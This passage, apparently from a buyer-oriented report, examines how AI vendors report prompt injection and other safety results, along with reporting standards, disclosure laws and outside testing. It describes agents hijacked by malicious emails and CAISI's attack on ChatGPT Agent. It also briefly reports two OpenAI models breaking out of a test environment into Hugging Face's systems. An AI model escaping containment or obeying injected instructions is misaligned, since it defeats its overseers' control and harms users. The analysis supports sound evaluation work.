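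A company that buys Claude through Bedrock and wants a browser agent would therefore have to use the older computer use tool or build its own browser tool. A custom tool might not get the automatic scanning, as happened to customers with custom tools in May. Anthropic's description of the scanning does not distinguish between cloud platforms, so the company should ask whether the classifiers run on the one it uses. A reseller can also add its own filters, which would make the system safer or more obstructive in ways the developer's card does not cover.

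An application built on the model changes more. Suppose the company buys an email agent instead of building one, from a smaller firm that built it on a Claude or GPT model. That firm wrote the system prompt, connected the mailbox, chose the thinking level and decided what the agent may do without permission. The model developer's card may be the only safety document the firm can offer, and it describes none of those choices.

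Some of the choices can undo a protection by accident. Claude can return several actions in one turn, such as clicking on a field, typing into it and pressing a key. If an application asks a person to approve consequential actions, Anthropic tells developers to request approval before each one. An application that asked only once per turn could let several actions through on one approval.

Other choices make the application safer than a buyer would expect from the model's figures. Anthropic describes human confirmation of irreversible actions as "the single most effective mitigation against prompt injection", however well the classifiers perform. It also advises developers to withhold any access the task does not require. An email agent that can draft but not send could still be hijacked, and its attack success rate might not change. But a successful attack would do less damage, and neither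 the raw rate nor the safeguarded rate measures that reduction.

### Figures that go out of date

A figure for exactly the right configuration can still be out of date, because attacks improve even when the product stays the same. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that browser attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards and 1.4% with its newly improved ones. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that a later set of attacks, supplied by professional red-teamers, succeeded against the same model 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025.

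The safeguards reduced successful attacks by more than 80% in the first test and by about 5% in the second. Anthropic ran the first test with thinking off and the second with it on, so the new attacks may not explain the whole change. Even so, a customer who kept the old model and safeguards could no longer rely on the 1.4% figure.

Vendors respond by changing the safeguards, usually under the same product name. Anthropic collects attacks that succeed against its current models in a library, which it uses to train later models and update the safeguards. The figure for Opus 4.8 fell from 0.5% to 0.08% when its safeguards changed, but the model kept its name. A change could also raise the figure. With safeguards on, Anthropic accepted a slightly higher rate of successful coding attacks on Opus 4.8 than on Opus 4.7 because it judged the new version to have a better balance between security and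 false alarms.

The model answering a request may not be the one the customer selected. Some of Anthropic's safety classifiers pass requests from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Opus 5 with this fallback was slightly less aligned on some measures than Opus 5 alone, because the older model scored lower. It still considers the combination safer, since Opus 4.8 is less capable of doing harm. A buyer comparing alignment scores needs to know whether the scores include the fallback.

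The documents also change after publication. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026. On 22 September, it revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had run the original test with the wrong configuration. The change log does not give the earlier scores. OpenAI also added results that day for Astra on updated versions of some alignment tests, so the card now contains two sets of results for one model.

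Anthropic corrected several capability scores in its Opus 4.6 card in the weeks after release. Better detection of cheating lowered one score on BrowseComp, a web research test, from 83.97% to 83.73%. That difference is too small to change a buyer's choice of vendor, but the mislabelled thinking tests that Anthropic disclosed in the Fable 5.1 card affected safety results. Some cards are also incomplete at first. Anthropic published the Opus 5 card before setting up the live contest in which people would attack the model, and promised to add the results later.

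A buyer should therefore keep a dated copy of any card it relies on and reread the change log before signing. After signing, the buyer will hear about changes to the model or its safeguards only if the vendor chooses to announce them or the contract requires notice.

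## Why has no common reporting standard taken hold?

Economic theory suggests that vendors should publish comparable safety figures without being forced to. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the argument in 1981. Suppose five vendors run the same prompt injection test and get attack success rates of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. If none of them publishes, a buyer who knows the five rates but not which vendor has which will assume each vendor's rate is the average, 15.2%. The three vendors below that average gain by publishing. The buyer can then work out that the other two average 30%, so the vendor with 20% gains by publishing too, and the buyer can infer that the last vendor's rate is 40%.

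The argument assumes that buyers can check the claims and that a claim means the same thing whoever makes it. In Grossman's version, sellers can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. The AI vendor with the 40% rate doesn't need to lie, because it can run an easier test and truthfully publish 2%. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 alone contained injection figures from 0% to 95%. If every vendor can find a flattering number, buyers learn little from one, and the vendor with the safest product gains little by publishing.

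Buyers also have to know that a silent vendor is withholding information. The economist Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that firms can safely stay silent if outsiders cannot tell whether they have the information. Google published no absolute injection rate for Gemini 3, and buyers cannot tell whether it measured one. People may also be too trusting. In laboratory experiments that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, players who received no report from a seller were less suspicious than they should have been.

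Anthropic's 31.5% gave other vendors a reason to be cautious, because VentureBeat could quote it against the company but had no number to quote against Google. VentureBeat did criticise the companies that had disclosed less, so silence had a downside too. But readers can only notice a gap if they know what a full disclosure looks like, whereas anyone can see that 31.5% is large.

Anthropic kept publishing unflattering results, including the 56.87% for coding in its September card, so fear of bad press is not the only factor. Vendors may also disclose more once they share a test. Less than two months after Anthropic published a Gray Swan comparison that its own models led, OpenAI published Gray Swan results, including a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol that was worse than Anthropic's. Grossman and Milgrom would have predicted this sequence, but it is weak evidence for their view because OpenAI also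 needed to replace the two tests it had just dropped.

Legal liability might give developers a stronger incentive to test well, but CSET found that the harm from an AI system's output is hard to quantify, and that a liable company could test thoroughly without sharing the results.

### The case against one fixed measure

Vendors and researchers have reasons beyond self-interest for resisting a single measure, including the risk of helping attackers. Lee (2024) warned in *No Safety Without Standards* that published red-team findings could become a blueprint for exploiting a model.

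The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold the text of a working attack, but not the test method. Knowing that a tester made 15 attempts in each of 28 scenarios with safeguards off doesn't enable anyone to hijack an email agent. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED advises evaluators to document their metrics, protocols and the configuration they tested, and to withhold details that would enable misuse or spoil the test.

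Some details fall in between, such as exactly how a tester got past a particular filter. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, suggests that developers give these details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in their public reports.

Threats also change faster than standards bodies work. Gray Swan aims to replace its list of attacks every quarter. NIST, the US standards agency, issued a draft of its guidance on benchmark testing in January 2026, and an international network of government institutes was still citing the draft in July. A standard that named particular attacks would be out of date before anyone adopted it. A rule requiring vendors to state the source, collection date and number of their attacks would avoid this problem. If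 Anthropic and OpenAI had both followed such a rule, buyers could have seen how much the attack lists behind their two results for Sol differed.

A third objection is that companies learn to pass whatever test matters. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that recognised the official emissions test and cut emissions while it was running. An AI vendor could similarly train its model on the attacks in a benchmark that every buyer uses. Testers can make this harder by keeping the material secret. In August 2026, NIST began a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, although it starts with image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). Using more than one test also helps. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cars by measuring their emissions on ordinary roads.

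Finally, products differ, so the company with the email agent learns little about its own risk from a test for a coding agent. NIST itself has moved towards tailored tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that NIST's August 2026 draft on the "TEVV-Athlon" framework helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. But when two vendors use tailored tests, nobody can compare their figures.

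A partial answer is to standardise some parts of a test and leave others open. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, separates the scoring of a model's answers from the way a tester obtains them. Government institutes from ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU, wrote it. Under the guide, the scoring criteria and the grader should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings can vary if the aim is to find the best each model can do. For prompt injection, vendors could agree on what counts as a successful attack and how to judge it, and still run separate tests for mailboxes, browsers and code editors.

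### Standards for reporting

A standard can specify how vendors report results, how they run tests, or what result counts as a pass. Most attempts so far have gone no further than reporting.

STREAM deals only with reporting. McCaslin and colleagues say that it covers neither the quality of the tests nor the conclusions a developer draws from them. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and produced a checklist of 28 criteria with a three-page template. Under STREAM, a developer states:

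- the exact model version, and which safeguards were active;
- how many questions the test had and how many times it was run;
- the margin of error;
- whether anyone checked an automated grader against people;
- what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion;
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025. They chose companies with some of the most detailed reports and counted the criteria each report at least partly met. OpenAI's o3 report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one laboratory-protocol test, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long biology questions. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

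The reports had different gaps. On a virology test that all three companies used, Google gave margins of error but no scores for human experts, while the other two gave expert scores but no margins of error. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion in part or in full, so each company could have improved a good deal by copying the others. None of the companies gave an example question, fully described how the testers had prompted the model, or said what evidence would have proved its conclusions wrong.

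The virology test also shows that a change in method can hide a difference between models. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The test's maker, SecureBio, later ran both models with its recommended method, which requires the model to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that the newer model knew no more about troubleshooting virology experiments than the old one. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so better reporting alone would not have prevented the mistake.

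All three companies published their reports before STREAM existed, so the scores do not measure whether vendors have followed it. Reed and colleagues helped write the checklist, and they acknowledge that applying it takes judgement. They gave each company's safety team a chance to object.

STREAM's first version leaves out red-teaming, and therefore prompt injection, but several of its criteria would transfer easily. If OpenAI had followed the criteria on safeguards, test size and grading when it reported its 0.963, it would have answered most of the questions about that figure.

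A newer approach stores test results as structured records that software can compare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, built on Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public database for results. The system ties each score to a precise description. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" becomes a result on a named 500-question version of that mathematics benchmark, with the reporting organisation and scoring rule attached. A similar record could distinguish Sol's two Gray Swan results.

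The database held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, contributed by 30 organisations. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both tested the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none. Some of these gaps may be due to how the data was collected, since part of it came from public leaderboards that show little beyond the score.

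For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party reported a result, so buyers usually have nothing to check a figure against. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold Reuel and colleagues set.

Evaluation Cards flag missing information but give no grades and set no pass mark. The EvalEval Coalition's guide, *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers*, treats an undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made". If enough buyers used the cards, withholding information would arouse some of the suspicion that Grossman and Milgrom assumed. But developers can ignore the system, and it can only display information that someone has published.

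### Guidance on running tests

NIST gives more detail on how to run a test, but following its guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft guidance, known as AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, but evaluators remain free to choose their own benchmarks. NIST said it wanted to hear from procurement specialists, among others.

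Parts of the NIST draft would help buyers directly. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), evaluators should consider publishing results for individual test items as well as averages, release transcripts, and qualify their claims. Item-level results would show a buyer whether an attacker had broken many scenarios once each or one scenario many times.

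The Princeton researchers thought the draft focused too much on average performance. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that the same agent often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on the next. An agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably, though both can have the same average. An average also counts a reply in the wrong format and a deleted database as equal failures. The researchers asked NIST to recommend repeated runs and reports of the worst outcomes.

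NIST has since added other pieces. In February 2026, NIST published AI 800-3, which offers better ways to calculate the uncertainty in benchmark scores. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft set of shared terms for attacks on AI agents and defences against them. Common vocabulary would at least stop vendors from using one name for different attacks. Then came NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which opened a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with a task to comments until 22 February 2027. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's current name for AI.)

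The international network's July guide builds on AI 800-2, but it excludes red-teaming and other tests of safeguards, and leaves tests of agents largely to other documents. Prompt injection tests are red-team tests of agents, so both limits affect a company using them to compare email agents. The guide also offers no advice on interpreting results.

The institutions that would write the missing parts have limited powers and, in the American case, uncertain leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported in November that the NIST centre responsible for AI testing had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The centre did issue the uplift draft later that month. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute hopes to develop practices that could later inform formal standards,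 but does not want to impose requirements on developers.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are also developing a series on testing AI systems, numbered 42119. One part, a technical specification from 2025, explains how to apply established software-testing standards to AI, and the bodies have planned another on red-teaming. Testers who follow documents of this kind share a common process but still choose the attacks and the acceptable failure rate themselves.

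### Grades and certificates

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, has gone furthest towards a common grade. Its AILuminate benchmark, first released in December 2024, measures how often a chat model gives unacceptable answers to prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons supplies the prompts and the automated judge, and keeps half of the 24,000 prompts secret so that developers cannot train on them.

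AILuminate has five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". A model earns "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its answers break the rules. The other four grades depend on a reference system built from smaller, openly available models. If the reference system broke the rules in 4% of its answers, a model would be "Very Good" below 2%, "Good" from 2% to 6%, "Fair" up to 12% and "Poor" above that. These four grades therefore measure a model against the reference system, and the same grade could represent a different failure rate if MLCommons changed that system. In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was "Very Good", GPT-4o was "Good", and no model was "Excellent".

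Testing a model with ordinary harmful requests reveals little about how it handles a determined attacker, so MLCommons released a trial version of a jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. It gives a model the same requests with and without a jailbreak and reports the drop in its safety score, which averaged about 20 percentage points across 39 text models. As with raw and safeguarded rates, readers can compare two conditions measured in the same way. But the attacker in this test is the user. Neither MLCommons benchmark measures what happens when a stranger's email hijacks an agent, so neither could replace the injection figures in vendors' cards.

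The US government may have a testing standard that buyers cannot see. In *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, Wang (2026) reported in August that officials had completed a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models but had not disclosed the document or its metrics.

An accredited auditor can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, but the standard assesses how the company manages AI risk rather than how safe its products are. The company has to assign responsibility for AI risks, assess them, and keep reviewing how it handles them. Amazon's cloud business announced its certification in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. The certificate is useful evidence that someone at the vendor is responsible for AI risk. However, the standard sets no maximum attack success rate and does not require a vendor to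 publish its own rate, so two certified vendors' products can differ widely in how well they resist attacks.

It is hard to say how widely companies use most of these documents. A NIST report found that AI standards are often developed without a formal way to measure adoption, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*.

| Attempt | How results are reported | How tests are run | What level passes | Known use |
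|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Detailed checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks | Left to the developer | None | Voluntary; Reed and colleagues scored three reports |
| Evaluation Cards | Common record format | Left to the evaluator | None | Results from 30 organisations |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Advice | Advice | None | January 2026 draft; basis for the international network's guide |
| AILuminate | Common grades | Fixed prompts and judge | Five grades, mostly relative to a reference | MLCommons has graded models from several large vendors |
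| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not covered | Not covered | Certifies the company's management system | Certified companies include Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic |

### What happened with antivirus software

Buyers of antivirus software once faced a similar problem. Every vendor claimed to detect nearly all threats, and few customers could check. From 1998, the magazine *Virus Bulletin* ran a common test, giving its VB100 award to products that detected every virus on the WildList, a shared catalogue of viruses known to be spreading, without raising false alarms on clean files. But criminals began to produce new malicious programs much faster than anyone could catalogue them, and many of these did not copy themselves as the listed viruses did. A product could therefore earn the award and still miss much of the malware its users encountered.

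Independent laboratories developed more realistic tests that exposed antivirus products to live threats, but vendors complained that some of these tests were badly run. In 2008, vendors and testers founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), which adopted a protocol for testers in 2018. A laboratory that follows the protocol announces a test in advance, explains the method, and lets vendors comment and dispute results. AMTSO then reports whether the test complied. The laboratory still chooses the threats and the scoring method, and the protocol sets no pass level.

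Critics had long objected that AMTSO, an organisation full of vendors, was writing rules for the people who tested them. In September 2018, the testing company NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, under US competition law. It accused the vendors of conspiring to avoid testers who did not follow AMTSO's protocol. The defendants denied wrongdoing, and NSS Labs dropped the case in 2019, so no court ruled on the accusation. The vendors had a reasonable case for some influence, since a tester who misconfigures a product will publish a misleading result. But if vendors can object to a test before it starts, they can also delay or discourage tests they expect to fail.

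The same tension exists in AI testing. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were all involved in Gray Swan's first injection contest, and their expertise probably improved it. But if they also decided which contests counted as valid, testers would have the same complaint as NSS Labs.

Antivirus buyers never had a single agreed measure, but several laboratories each tested many products at the same time, against the same threats and by a published method. Buyers could compare products within a single test, though not scores from different laboratories. Most of the figures in AI vendors' cards still come from tests that each vendor arranged for its own models.

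## What must vendors disclose by law, and who checks their claims?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have laws requiring AI developers to disclose safety information. None of these laws specifies a test, a unit or a pass mark, so they don't give commercial buyers comparable numbers. They require some documents and penalize some false statements, but much of the most useful information goes to regulators instead of customers.

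### California

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can put all of this in its system card. A large developer that published the card for a frontier model late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, could now face a penalty of up to $1 million.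 A release made mainly so that others can evaluate a model does not count as deployment, so a vendor might try to avoid the deadline by arguing that an "experimental" release is exempt.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escapes control. A stranger's email that tricks an agent into forwarding a contract falls far short of this definition. Developers could remove every prompt injection and over-refusal result from their cards without violating SB 53.

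The rule against false statements has the same limit. A large developer can be penalized up to $1 million for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about whether it follows its own safety framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The rule would not normally cover an inflated prompt injection score, though general laws against deceptive advertising might.

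SB 53 also makes large developers publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a promise in the framework becomes a legal duty. But each developer writes its own promises, and vague ones are harder to break. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, shows how much the wording varied in December 2025. A model reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gave novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model reached Google DeepMind's lowest threshold for weapons risk if its help would add to expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Two vendors could therefore both truthfully report that a model was below the threshold while using different criteria.

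Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents, so buyers will not learn which vendor had them.

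### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeats much of California's wording. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Only the Attorney General can sue for those penalties, so a customer misled by a transparency report has no claim under the Act.

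New York's Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. The office can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", so it could eventually help buyers by asking vendors for test conditions in a common format. However, any such rule would have to serve the Act's purposes, which centre on catastrophic risk.

New York has started to prepare for enforcement. The Attorney General announced an AI unit on 17 November 2026, and the new office has opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A proposed successor to the act, described in StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), would also require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, but it is not law. The state is also setting up a research centre to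 examine, among other things, whether AI systems can be manipulated, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). That research is closer to the concerns of the company with the email agent than anything in the RAISE Act.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, under a law its governor signed on 6 July 2026. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor will check whether the developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks and assess its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It chooses the redactions, within limits, and no state body has an explicit right to see the full version.

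In the engrossed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the Illinois law, the Illinois General Assembly tried to keep auditors independent. The bill barred auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and developers could not make payment depend on the result. It also required risk summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". A common file format would make the summaries easier to collect, but the tests behind them could still differ.

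Even if an Illinois audit finds that a developer fully followed its framework, buyers may learn nothing from it about prompt injection. DLA Piper considers it an open question whether the published reports will affect businesses that build on the audited models.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more developers and gives the regulator stronger powers. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026)). If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, including with adversarial attacks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations.

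Under the Act, the public gets a summary of the material used to train the model. Businesses that build the model into their own systems get documentation meant to give them a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can request the full technical documentation.

Test results are mostly in the documentation for the AI Office. The developer of a model with systemic risk must describe how it evaluated the model, including the metrics and results, and any red-teaming. The documentation that the Act requires for businesses building on the model includes items such as the licence, the maximum input size, the tools needed for integration and the type of training data, but not safety test results. A company that builds its own email agent on a vendor's API would probably qualify for this documentation, but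 a company that buys a finished agent usually would not.

Most large vendors, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a developer of a model with systemic risk sends the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. The developer publishes a summary only if that is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code requires developers to define "measurable" risk levels, as METR's comparison notes, but each developer defines its own. Businesses that build on a model can ask for further information they need to integrate it, and signatories should normally provide it within 14 days.

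A developer can be fined for giving the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provision does not cover claims in a sales presentation, so it protects the regulator's information more directly than a customer's. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to the market.

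The AI Office has begun to use its powers, with limited staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

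In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, quotes the European Parliament member Brando Benifei complaining that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The article also describes an EU channel through which businesses that build on general-purpose models can complain if they believe a developer's technical documentation or cybersecurity falls short. The American state laws do not offer these businesses that remedy.

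A separate part of the AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to state in the instructions for use the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them. But the EU has postponed these rules for most such systems until 2 December 2027, and providers will still choose the metrics. An ordinary email agent would probably not count as high-risk.

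| Law | Status in December 2026 | Public information | Restricted information | Maximum penalty for false statements | Fixed safety metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Summary of training material | Test results for the AI Office; integration details for businesses building on the model | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for misleading replies to the regulator | None |
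| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Safety framework; summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | None |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | Much the same, plus the unredacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | None |

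### The White House Accord

The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported the first deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Bills to regulate frontier AI, including a draft that would license independent auditors, are before Congress but are not law.

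The companies are to hire auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due. Until then, an auditor can check a company against its own policies or against standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, but not against the Accord's minimum.

Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff follow its policies. An auditor might check that nobody can release a model until the safety team has approved it, or that the company keeps records of failed tests. Either check would make the vendor's published figures more believable. An auditor might have caught Anthropic's mislabelled thinking tests, for example. But two companies with excellent controls could still report prompt injection in units that can't be compared.

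### Who tests models from outside?

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before and after release under voluntary agreements with developers. Neither can force a company to hand over an unreleased model. Developers who cooperate get expert testing and a chance to fix problems before the public hears of them.

Government testers can get much deeper access than customers do. OpenAI described one example in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). It gave UK AISI details of how unreleased safeguards worked, and versions of its models with certain protections removed, to test its safeguards against biological misuse. CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. By combining ordinary software flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, CAISI could control the systems the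 agent had access to and impersonate the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

This kind of testing makes products safer, and a buyer benefits even without reading the results. But OpenAI chose when and how to describe the work. The 50% figure concerns a single attack on a product that OpenAI then repaired, so it is not an attack success rate for ChatGPT Agent. There was also no matching test of a competitor.

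The British institute often publishes its findings without naming the models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of biological misuse requests on one model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. This is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but a buyer cannot use it to choose between vendors.

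A tester can publish more freely when it does not need the developer's permission to use the model. In September 2025, CAISI compared open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with several American models. It found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. The company with the email agent needs this sort of comparison, in which one tester runs the same attacks on several vendors' models. CAISI is a US government body and had an interest in the outcome, so a buyer should look at the choice of tests as well as the result. The models it tested are now old, and by November 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

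METR mainly tests whether models can carry out long tasks by themselves, which matters for catastrophic risk. It accepts free access to models from developers but no payment for its evaluations, though it is still not fully independent. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required the right to approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. With less access, METR could have published without OpenAI's approval but would have known less about the model. Other outside testers face the same choice.

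Commercial red teams such as Gray Swan do most of the outside testing for prompt injection. Their access ranges from models with the usual filters switched off to the public endpoints any customer can use. A developer that pays for a test usually decides what to put in its card, and the disclosure laws do little to change this. In California and New York, a large developer must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risk. It does not have to publish their conclusions, so it could name respected evaluators in its card and leave out what they disagreed with.

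### Two indexes that grade companies

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives letter grades to nine AI companies. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. It used public documents and a survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts could weight the indicators as they saw fit. Their individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot tell how much they disagreed.

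| Company | Overall grade | Score (A+ = 4.3) | Grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Only four of the 37 indicators are benchmarks of how models behave, and all four are in the current-harms area. None is specifically about prompt injection. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored higher than Meta on current harms but lower overall. The current-harms grade also covers user privacy, watermarking and military work, among other things, so a vendor could lose marks for a defence contract that has no bearing on how its email agent handles a malicious message.

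Some indicators also reflect the institute's own priorities. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. These are reasonable things to track given the index's main concern, catastrophic risk, but they are of little use for comparing office software. Buyers should take seriously the index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn earlier pledges to pause development if a model approached a danger threshold. A vendor may therefore drop a voluntary commitment in its safety framework before a customer's contract ends.

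The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much AI companies disclose. Its December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company built its main model, what it says about the model, and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, so the 18-point fall does not measure how much any one company's openness declined.

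In 2023, researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit that releases open models, and other groups objected to the first edition. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* argued that many indicators concerned a company's products and policies more than openness about the model. The score also has a more basic limit, because a company earns a point for disclosing a result whether the result is good or bad. Anthropic would get the same credit for publishing an attack success rate of 31.5% as for 0.5%.

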